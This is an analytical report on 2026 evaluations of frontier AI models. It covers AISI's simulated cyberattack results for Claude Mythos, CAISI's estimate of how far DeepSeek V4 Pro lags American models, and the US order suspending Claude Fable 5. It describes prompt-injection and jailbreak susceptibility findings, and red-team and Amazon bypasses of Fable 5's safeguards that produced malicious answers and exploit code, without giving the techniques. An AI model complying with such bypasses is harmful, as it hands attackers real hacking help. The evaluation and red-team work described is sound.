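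124 ÷ 7 ≈ 18 steps

When Mythos failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average. Most of its lead came from the three attempts that got past whatever had stopped the others.

AISI's chart shows the average and the best and worst attempts, which isn't enough to calculate the standard error, but it is possible to calculate the smallest it could be. If all seven incomplete attempts had ended at the same point, the standard deviation would be about 6.9 steps and the standard error 6.9 ÷ √10 ≈ 2.2. The 95% interval for Mythos would then run from about 18 to 26 steps. The seven attempts surely varied, so the interval should be wider.

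Opus 4.6's average of 16 is just outside even the narrowest version of that interval, and is itself uncertain. The difference in average steps is better evidence than 3 completions against 0, but it doesn't establish on its own that Mythos was a real advance. The steps also vary in difficulty, so a six-step lead doesn't correspond to a particular amount of skill. The evidence for a real advance is strongest when the simulated attack is combined with the expert puzzles and Anthropic's larger tests. On CyberGym, for example, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real software, Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. With that many tasks, chance shifts either score by only two or three points in each direction.

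### A stronger version in May

On 13 May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos. The new checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten in April. The Wilson intervals for the two success rates overlap, at about 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, but a direct test also gives only weak evidence of a difference. If both checkpoints had been equally good, the nine successes in 20 attempts would have split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do, and this is some further evidence that it was better.

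Anthropic's partner companies may have had the newer checkpoint since April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) distinguishes an "early" Mythos from a much stronger "April" version that Anthropic gave to the partners on 7 April, and treats AISI's May results as results for the April version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports that the partners had the checkpoint that AISI tested in May. If so, AISI's first post described a weaker model than the one about 50 companies were already using, and readers in April could not have known this.

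This confused the debate over whether Mythos was special. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early Mythos, and some people took such results as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the early Mythos very close to GPT-5.5. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

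Epoch AI was less sure about the other half of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos is much better at *finding* unknown flaws. AISI's simulated attacks and most benchmarks provide little evidence on this, because they mainly test whether a model can exploit flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, but curl is heavily audited and its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools.

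XBOW, a security company that also tested the model, was more impressed. The Decoder reported that XBOW found Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked at least as well and cost less.

### Alarm and reassurance from the same results

AISI noted that the simulated networks in its April tests had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often use. Models were also not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, and AISI had told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

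AISI probably underestimated the model's skill because it limited the number of tokens the model could use, but the score may overstate the danger to a real company because the test had no defenders. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so they may not cancel out.

Newspapers and trade sites drew very different conclusions from the same few numbers. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the results as a warning. AISI hadn't used the word "unprecedented" in its post, and had called Mythos "a step up" at a time when models were already improving quickly. The article mentioned the controlled conditions, but towards the end it quoted a security adviser who called the government's response an "alarm bell".

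By contrast, Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, on the technology site DIGIT, stressed that the model "only" managed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and called the results a useful reality check. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* also said "only three", but gave most of its space to AISI's caveats and advice.

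It is hard to justify saying "only" three of ten attempts succeeded, because an attacker who fails can try again. Five independent attempts with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Even at 11%, the bottom of the Wilson interval, the chance would be about 44%. Retrying is much harder if defenders are watching the network, because they may shut the attacker out after the first failure. AISI's tests did not include defenders, so the results are not evidence of how much difference they would make.

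Quinn also read too much into Mythos's failure on the Cooling Tower simulation. He accepted that it was not evidence of how well the model handled industrial equipment, but took it as a sign that Mythos lacked some of the skills needed for complicated networks. A month later, AISI had a version of Mythos that completed the simulation. Events over the following month fit the alarmed interpretation better, though it also went beyond the evidence on well-defended targets.

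AISI said that its next simulations would include active monitoring and a simulated response to attacks. RAND researchers called for the same thing in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, citing AISI's Mythos results as a sign that models would soon master undefended networks. Once several models complete an attack every time, the test no longer shows which is more capable.

### Officials who acted before the results

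On 7 April, the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks at the Treasury, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those invited.

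Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in an interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He made it sound a little less dramatic by saying that the bankers were already in town. Bloomberg also quoted him as saying that Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the limited release as its own decision, based on its test results. Both accounts may be true, since the company had talked to US officials about the model before announcing it.

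On 10 April, three days before AISI first published anything on Mythos, the Bank of Canada met the country's major banks to discuss the model. The Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting.

These officials may have had some evidence to act on. The Americans had at least Anthropic's private briefings, and government bodies had tested the model before its release. But the officials lacked a public assessment that a bank's own security staff could read and question. Calling a meeting was still reasonable, because it took little effort and they could drop the matter if the claims turned out to be exaggerated.

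Waiting for AISI's results probably wouldn't have helped much either. Large banks monitor their networks and employ people to respond to intrusions, but AISI's simulations had no monitoring or responders. The results were therefore more relevant to a small firm with out-of-date software than to anyone Bessent and Powell had invited.

### Officials who drew on the results

The British government used AISI's work within two days. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warning that new models could increasingly do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. According to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*, they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable than earlier models and its estimate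 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every four months.

A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation, saying AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than any model it had tested before. "Incrementally" is much weaker than "substantially", but both words have some basis, because AISI had reported "continued improvement" on the puzzles and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. Despite the milder wording, Ofcom called the results a clear escalation and asked for more investment in defence.

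The advice hardly depended on the test results. The ministers asked company boards to take responsibility for cyber security, strengthen basic protections and prepare for incidents. AISI recommended regular updates, strict control over who can access systems, secure settings and thorough logging. The measures make sense for a company whether Mythos succeeds in 11% of attempts or 60%, and the ministers' letter would probably have recommended the same things even if Mythos had failed all ten attempts. On 30 March, a week before Anthropic's announcement, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had already published a joint post on how defenders could prepare for frontier AI. The test was still useful because it gave ministers a concrete reason to repeat familiar advice more urgently.

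In a speech on 22 April, Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build automated defences for the country's most important networks. The UK Government linked the speech to recent advances in frontier AI in general and to the previous week's open letter.

Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had requested the briefing. This information could be more useful to banks than AISI's simulations because it concerned their actual systems.

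On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority claimed in a joint statement that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and do so faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. AISI's second set of Mythos results, published two days earlier, doesn't establish this, because AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for the 32-step attack but didn't report how often experts complete it. The three institutions may also have had private evidence. On the published evidence, a model could sometimes complete an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a network that nobody was defending.

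## Measuring how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags, May 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, fifteen months after R1's apparently low training cost had shaken the stock market. The reaction was calmer this time, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. People mostly wanted to know how close the model came to the best American ones. On 1 May, within weeks of the release, CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

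The lag matters to officials partly because V4 Pro is an open-weight model. If an American company's new model can do something dangerous, the company can monitor its customers and cut them off. Nobody can do that with a model people have already downloaded, so the lag is roughly the time a government has to prepare.

### Nine benchmarks in five fields

CAISI ran V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks. The last row combines them into one score, with its 95% interval.

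| Field | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly predicted) | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
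| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Combined ability score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. CAISI wrote PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. CAISI also used the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outside parties may have seen. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but they are much less likely to have trained on PortBench or the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 questions.

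CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A faulty installation could have lowered the scores, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce the result DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, though, so a matching score doesn't show that V4 Pro was using its tools properly in the cyber and software tests.

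### Turning nine scores into one

CAISI combined the results with a version of item response theory, a method for working out how able students are and how hard exam questions are from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI's software searched for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The models didn't all have to take the same tests, because a model that has attempted only hard tasks gets credit for their difficulty.

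The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e to the power of θ − δ, so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability matters. CAISI stretched the scale so that 200 points triple the odds. For GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro this gives:

1260 − 800 = 460 points

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5 times the odds

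If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time (12.5 ÷ 13.5).

If V4 Pro scores 50% on a benchmark, GPT-5.5 should score below 93%, because benchmarks contain many tasks that are far too easy or too hard for both models. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, the same 460-point lead would give GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 99.8%. This is why the mathematics tests hardly separate the models. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so the two-point difference between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is about one problem.

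The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. If so, the better of two models should do better on every test, apart from chance. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, mostly by small margins, and lost heavily on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Its score of 800 therefore averages quite different strengths. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) notes a similar trade-off in its own ability test, which needs far fewer questions than a full benchmark but relies on extra assumptions.

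### Turning a score into months

CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew straight trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models. The lag is the horizontal distance on the chart, which is roughly eight months between GPT-5 and V4 Pro.

CAISI gave no margin of error for its estimate of an eight-month lag, but its scores allow a rough one. If GPT-5 scores about 800, the American frontier rose by 199 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of 28 points then corresponds to less than a month in either direction. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tests, which this margin doesn't cover.

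Others skip the trend line and look for the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this rule to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4. The rule is simple, but a small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch AI's general index of model capability, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just below the 150.00 that GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and the match could have moved to a later model such as Gemini 3 Pro, cutting the lag to less than five months. A trend line avoids such jumps by assuming that progress was steady.

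### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

CAISI calculated that on DeepSeek's own benchmarks V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek concluded more modestly that V4 Pro trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The two organisations therefore disagreed by a few months, less than the six suggested by comparing their benchmark results.

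All the leading models do well on many of the tests DeepSeek used. According to *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter article on the release, V4 Pro scored 95.2 on a mathematics competition, compared with 96.2 for Opus 4.6 and 97.7 for GPT-5.4. When scores are this close to the maximum, even a large difference in ability can change them by only a few points. DeepSeek also published some less flattering results, such as V4 Pro's 67.9 against GPT-5.4's 75.1 on Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests long programming tasks.

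Public questions may also favour open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The post describes its data as imperfect and warns that faulty hosting by outside providers could make open models look worse on the private tests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro itself.

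In CAISI's table, if CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are left out, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the remaining six tests. It trails by one point on GPQA-Diamond and by five on SWE-Bench Verified, which has known faults. Judged on those six tests alone, V4 Pro would seem about level with a two-month-old model, much as it did on DeepSeek's benchmarks.

### Who chose the tests

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) objected that these three tests account for the huge difference in the combined scores. CAISI's weighting adds to the problem because it gives equal weight to each of the five fields, and to each benchmark within a field. If those weights apply to the nine tests that V4 Pro took, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 count for 20% each and PortBench for 10%. Together they make up half of the result, while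 three mathematics tests share a fifth.

There is a good case for giving hard tests a lot of weight, since easy ones don't distinguish the models. CAISI says it committed to its whole suite in advance, rather than picking benchmarks whose results suited it. DeepSeek could see its scores before deciding what to publish, so CAISI's selection deserves more trust than DeepSeek's.

The commitment has limits, though. CAISI didn't link to a dated list, so readers have to take its word. It also had a good idea of where Chinese models were weak, because NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) had reported the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. That November, CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, without using any of the three tests on which V4 Pro later did so badly.

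One of CAISI's charts makes the contrast look starker than it is, because it sets DeepSeek's benchmarks beside only those tests from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags". The estimate of an eight-month lag uses the full suite.

CAISI changed the suite again for its July report on GLM-5.2. The results table has no score for ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, and it adds a cyber benchmark called ExploitBench. Testers have to replace benchmarks as models improve, but this makes it hard to say how much of the drop in the lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, reflects real progress.

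### Tests that outsiders can't check

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for broken tasks or unfair scoring. CAISI promised to publish a detailed description, but the questions have to stay secret for the test to be useful. CAISI's July report does give a standard error of 5.4 points for V4 Pro's score, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 33% to 54%, below Opus 4.6's 60%.

ARC-AGI-2 is easier to cross-check because an independent foundation runs it and publishes scores for other models. But CAISI averaged the scores differently, so its numbers don't exactly match the official ones. CTF-Archive-Diamond uses puzzles from a platform run by Arizona State University, and CAISI later described the benchmark as public.

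The CTF-Archive-Diamond score has a different problem. V4 Pro attempted only some of the puzzles, and CAISI predicted its results on the rest. CAISI estimated each puzzle's difficulty from other models' results, then used V4 Pro's ability score to calculate its chance of solving the puzzles it hadn't tried. Such predictions can work with little data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports predicting models' performance on eight safety benchmarks from 1% to 3% of the questions.

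CAISI labelled the 32% as a prediction, but didn't say how many puzzles V4 Pro had attempted or why it stopped there. The unattempted puzzles probably have little effect on the eight-month lag estimate. Statistical models of this kind are usually fitted so that only the attempted puzzles affect the ability score, and the 32% would be calculated afterwards from that score. The bigger risk is that the attempted puzzles were unusual in a way the difficulty estimates don't capture.

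Brand and Lambert also criticised the harness. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent, with a fixed budget of 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate programming tools, such as Claude Code. They said the low scores for moving small programs between languages seemed inconsistent with a real project, Bun, which had been moved to a new language with a million lines of changes.

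In its defence, CAISI says it treated all the models alike. This makes the comparison fairer, but V4 Pro's elicitation gap might still be larger or smaller than GPT-5.5's. If it is smaller, better tools would increase the lag. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

### A cost comparison with one American model

CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token.

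The rule makes sense for a buyer, who would compare V4 Pro with the cheapest adequate alternative. GPT-5.4 mini's ability score of 749 is also reasonably close to V4 Pro's 800. But a rule that removes expensive models can't show how much people who use those models would save by switching to V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which scored similarly on AISI's short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28.

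CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its result is weak evidence of what hard tasks cost. The result also depends on the kind of work. V4 Pro costs $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75, but its price for input it has recently processed is only about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's. V4 Pro's relative cost is therefore lower for an agent that keeps rereading the same long file than for a user who asks many short, unrelated questions.

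### An American agency judging a Chinese model

CAISI is hardly neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among CAISI's tasks. An official who wanted to report a large lag could do so by choosing harder tests, without falsifying any scores.

CAISI's main safeguard is that others can repeat much of its work. Anyone can download V4 Pro and run the public benchmarks, and CAISI published its scores, settings and formula. It has also reported results that favour DeepSeek. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek was usually the cheaper choice, whereas in September 2025 it had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

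DeepSeek also acknowledges a lag, though it has an incentive to understate it. The most useful check comes from testers independent of both DeepSeek and the American government.

### Four months, or four to seven

On 29 May 2026, four weeks after CAISI's evaluation, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

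Epoch AI averaged over the leading open models of 2026, whereas CAISI assessed only V4 Pro, which was not necessarily the best example. Brand and Lambert thought it underperformed for its size. Epoch AI and CAISI also combine different benchmarks, and CAISI gives unusually high weight to cyber and abstract reasoning. Brand and Lambert cite a chart based on Epoch AI's index in which the gap has stayed between three and seven months since R1. Even seven months is less than CAISI's estimate.

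Converting index points to months also explains some of the difference. Epoch AI describes its average gap as eight index points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Using that pair to convert points into time would give a lag about twice Epoch AI's and almost exactly CAISI's. The conversion is uncertain because the frontier moves unevenly. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

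AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber skills. The range is based on GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model at the time of testing. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

In AISI's tests, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks. On the network attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. V4 Pro's lag on the network attack must therefore be more than seven months, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight. AISI's token budget was much larger than CAISI's, so a tight token limit probably does not fully explain V4 Pro's poor cyber results in CAISI's tests. AISI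 regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

CAISI and AISI give different impressions of the trend. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, while AISI reported that the cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. They differ partly because American models improved sharply in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI's chart includes GPT-5.5, while AISI matched GLM-5.2 to models from before that jump. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will catch up with Mythos.

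A first indication came that same month, when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose developer had promised to release the weights within days. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos, which had completed it in three of ten. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Measured by average steps, its lag was a little over five months. The report also gave Kimi K3 a combined cyber score, using the same method as for V4 Pro, but with a wider interval because the score relied on only the 41 tasks of ExploitBench.

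Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, based on a Lyptus Research study of time horizons. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a new estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Five to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for cyber, though V4 Pro's lag is at or above the top of that range. A single number for AI in general is harder to defend, because Chinese models nearly match American ones in competition mathematics but are much further behind in hacking.

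### How officials used the results

The clearest example of official use is that of CAISI's first DeepSeek study, from September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and looked at security and censorship. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

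Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the study showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results give some support to a warning about DeepSeek, but CAISI had not tested foreign AI in general. Part of the performance comparison was also questionable. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) found most of the scores they checked close to DeepSeek's own, but thought a weak harness had made DeepSeek's models look much worse on SWE-Bench Verified.

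It is difficult to find an official decision that depended on the eight-month estimate. CFR's article argued that V4 Pro was no evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap, but it relied on DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months and on other estimates of an American lead of about seven months. AISI used its own estimate of the lag to urge organisations to strengthen their defences soon, which the National Cyber Security Centre had already told them to do. As with the Mythos results, the advice hardly depends on the exact number.

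## The export order on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after deciding that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. Fable 5 had similar abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, but Anthropic had added strong safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

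At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) called it the first time the US government had used export controls to pull an AI model off the market over a flaw of this kind.

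Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the order ended. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and the government had not published any measurement of how dangerous the flaw was.

### Who reported the flaw and what officials had seen

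Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found the flaw. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. He told them that the researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that attackers could use. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Neither of Anthropic's two main statements on the order mentions this request.

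Officials therefore had at least Amazon's warning, and Anthropic believes they based the order on a report by the Amazon researchers. Nobody has said publicly whether officials read the whole report or had anyone reproduce the result before they acted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which his staff had drafted with the department's export-control bureau. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter didn't specify the security concern and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

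The Amazon paper isn't public either, according to the security researcher Katie Moussouris, quoted in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing days before and had a strong incentive to play down the flaw.

Another warning came from AISI. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads its red team, posted that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers out of Fable 5. After two more days of work, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. SiliconANGLE initially linked the order to AISI's work but added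 that the connection was unclear, and Anthropic's later account mentions only the Amazon report.

AISI's result sounds at least as worrying as Amazon's. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim on 12 June that every bypass disclosed to it had produced either benign answers or minor findings. Perhaps Anthropic meant that the answers, though malicious, were no more useful than another model's.

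### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The government never set out its case in public, but a plausible one is easy to construct. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the general public from using those abilities. If Amazon's researchers had got past them at one point, a hostile intelligence service might get much further, and officials had no quick way of knowing how much further. They could reasonably have decided to suspend the model before measuring the danger.

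The order was a poor fit for that concern, though. On paper, it left Fable 5 available to American criminals. It also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic supplied only to organisations it trusted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards hardly affected that model. The order also cut off people who were using the models for defence. Paganini names NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the partners that lost access without notice.

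Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. On 30 June it reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. The company warned that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

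Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned the vulnerabilities the model identified but not the exploit code. The omission was significant because Anthropic later published a list of things Fable 5 should refuse to do, which includes developing exploits. The safeguards therefore seem to have allowed something they were meant to stop, even if the result was harmless.

Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54 signatories, and a day later Fortune (2026) put the number at about 100, including staff of Nvidia, Google and Sophos. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good"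 but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The signatories considered it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason while Chinese models were improving quickly.

These people know what is useful to an attacker, so their opinion deserves weight. But they wrote within two days about an unpublished paper and a model that Anthropic had already switched off, and most of them probably had to rely on Anthropic's description of the flaw. Their request for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks is reasonable whether or not they were right about this particular risk.

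### The measurement nobody published

Amazon's demonstration showed that the safeguards could fail, but not how much harm a failure would add, because that depends on what attackers can already do with other tools.

A severity test would measure both. Suppose testers collect 100 software vulnerabilities, ranging from easy to very hard, and count how many each model finds. The numbers below are invented.

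| Model | If the flaw is minor | If the flaw is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with its safeguards working | 0 | 0 |
| Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed | 30 | 70 |
| Best other public model | 30 | 30 |
| Mythos 5 | 80 | 80 |

The bypass works in both columns, and a demonstration of a few easy examples would look the same in both. The right comparison is with the best other public model, because an attacker who can't use Fable 5 will use that instead. The attacker gains nothing in the first column, provided both models find the same 30 vulnerabilities, and gains at least 40 vulnerabilities in the second. Comparing Fable 5's score with that of Mythos 5 indicates roughly how much of the underlying model's ability the bypass leaves locked.

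Anthropic's published comparison checked only whether other models could match the results Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. If the researchers had tried only easy vulnerabilities, weaker models would match those results even if the bypass also worked on hard ones. To rule this out, someone would have to try the bypass on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it didn't describe such a test. It also gave no success rates, so it's unclear whether a model that "could" find a vulnerability would do so every time or, say, once in fifty attempts.

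CAISI was well placed to run the missing test. It already had cyber benchmarks and results for other models, and NIST says developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A rough comparison would probably have taken days, and officials could have asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in the meantime. If Sacks is right that Amodei had already refused to withdraw the model, officials may have felt they had no gentler options left.

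### A common scale for safeguard flaws

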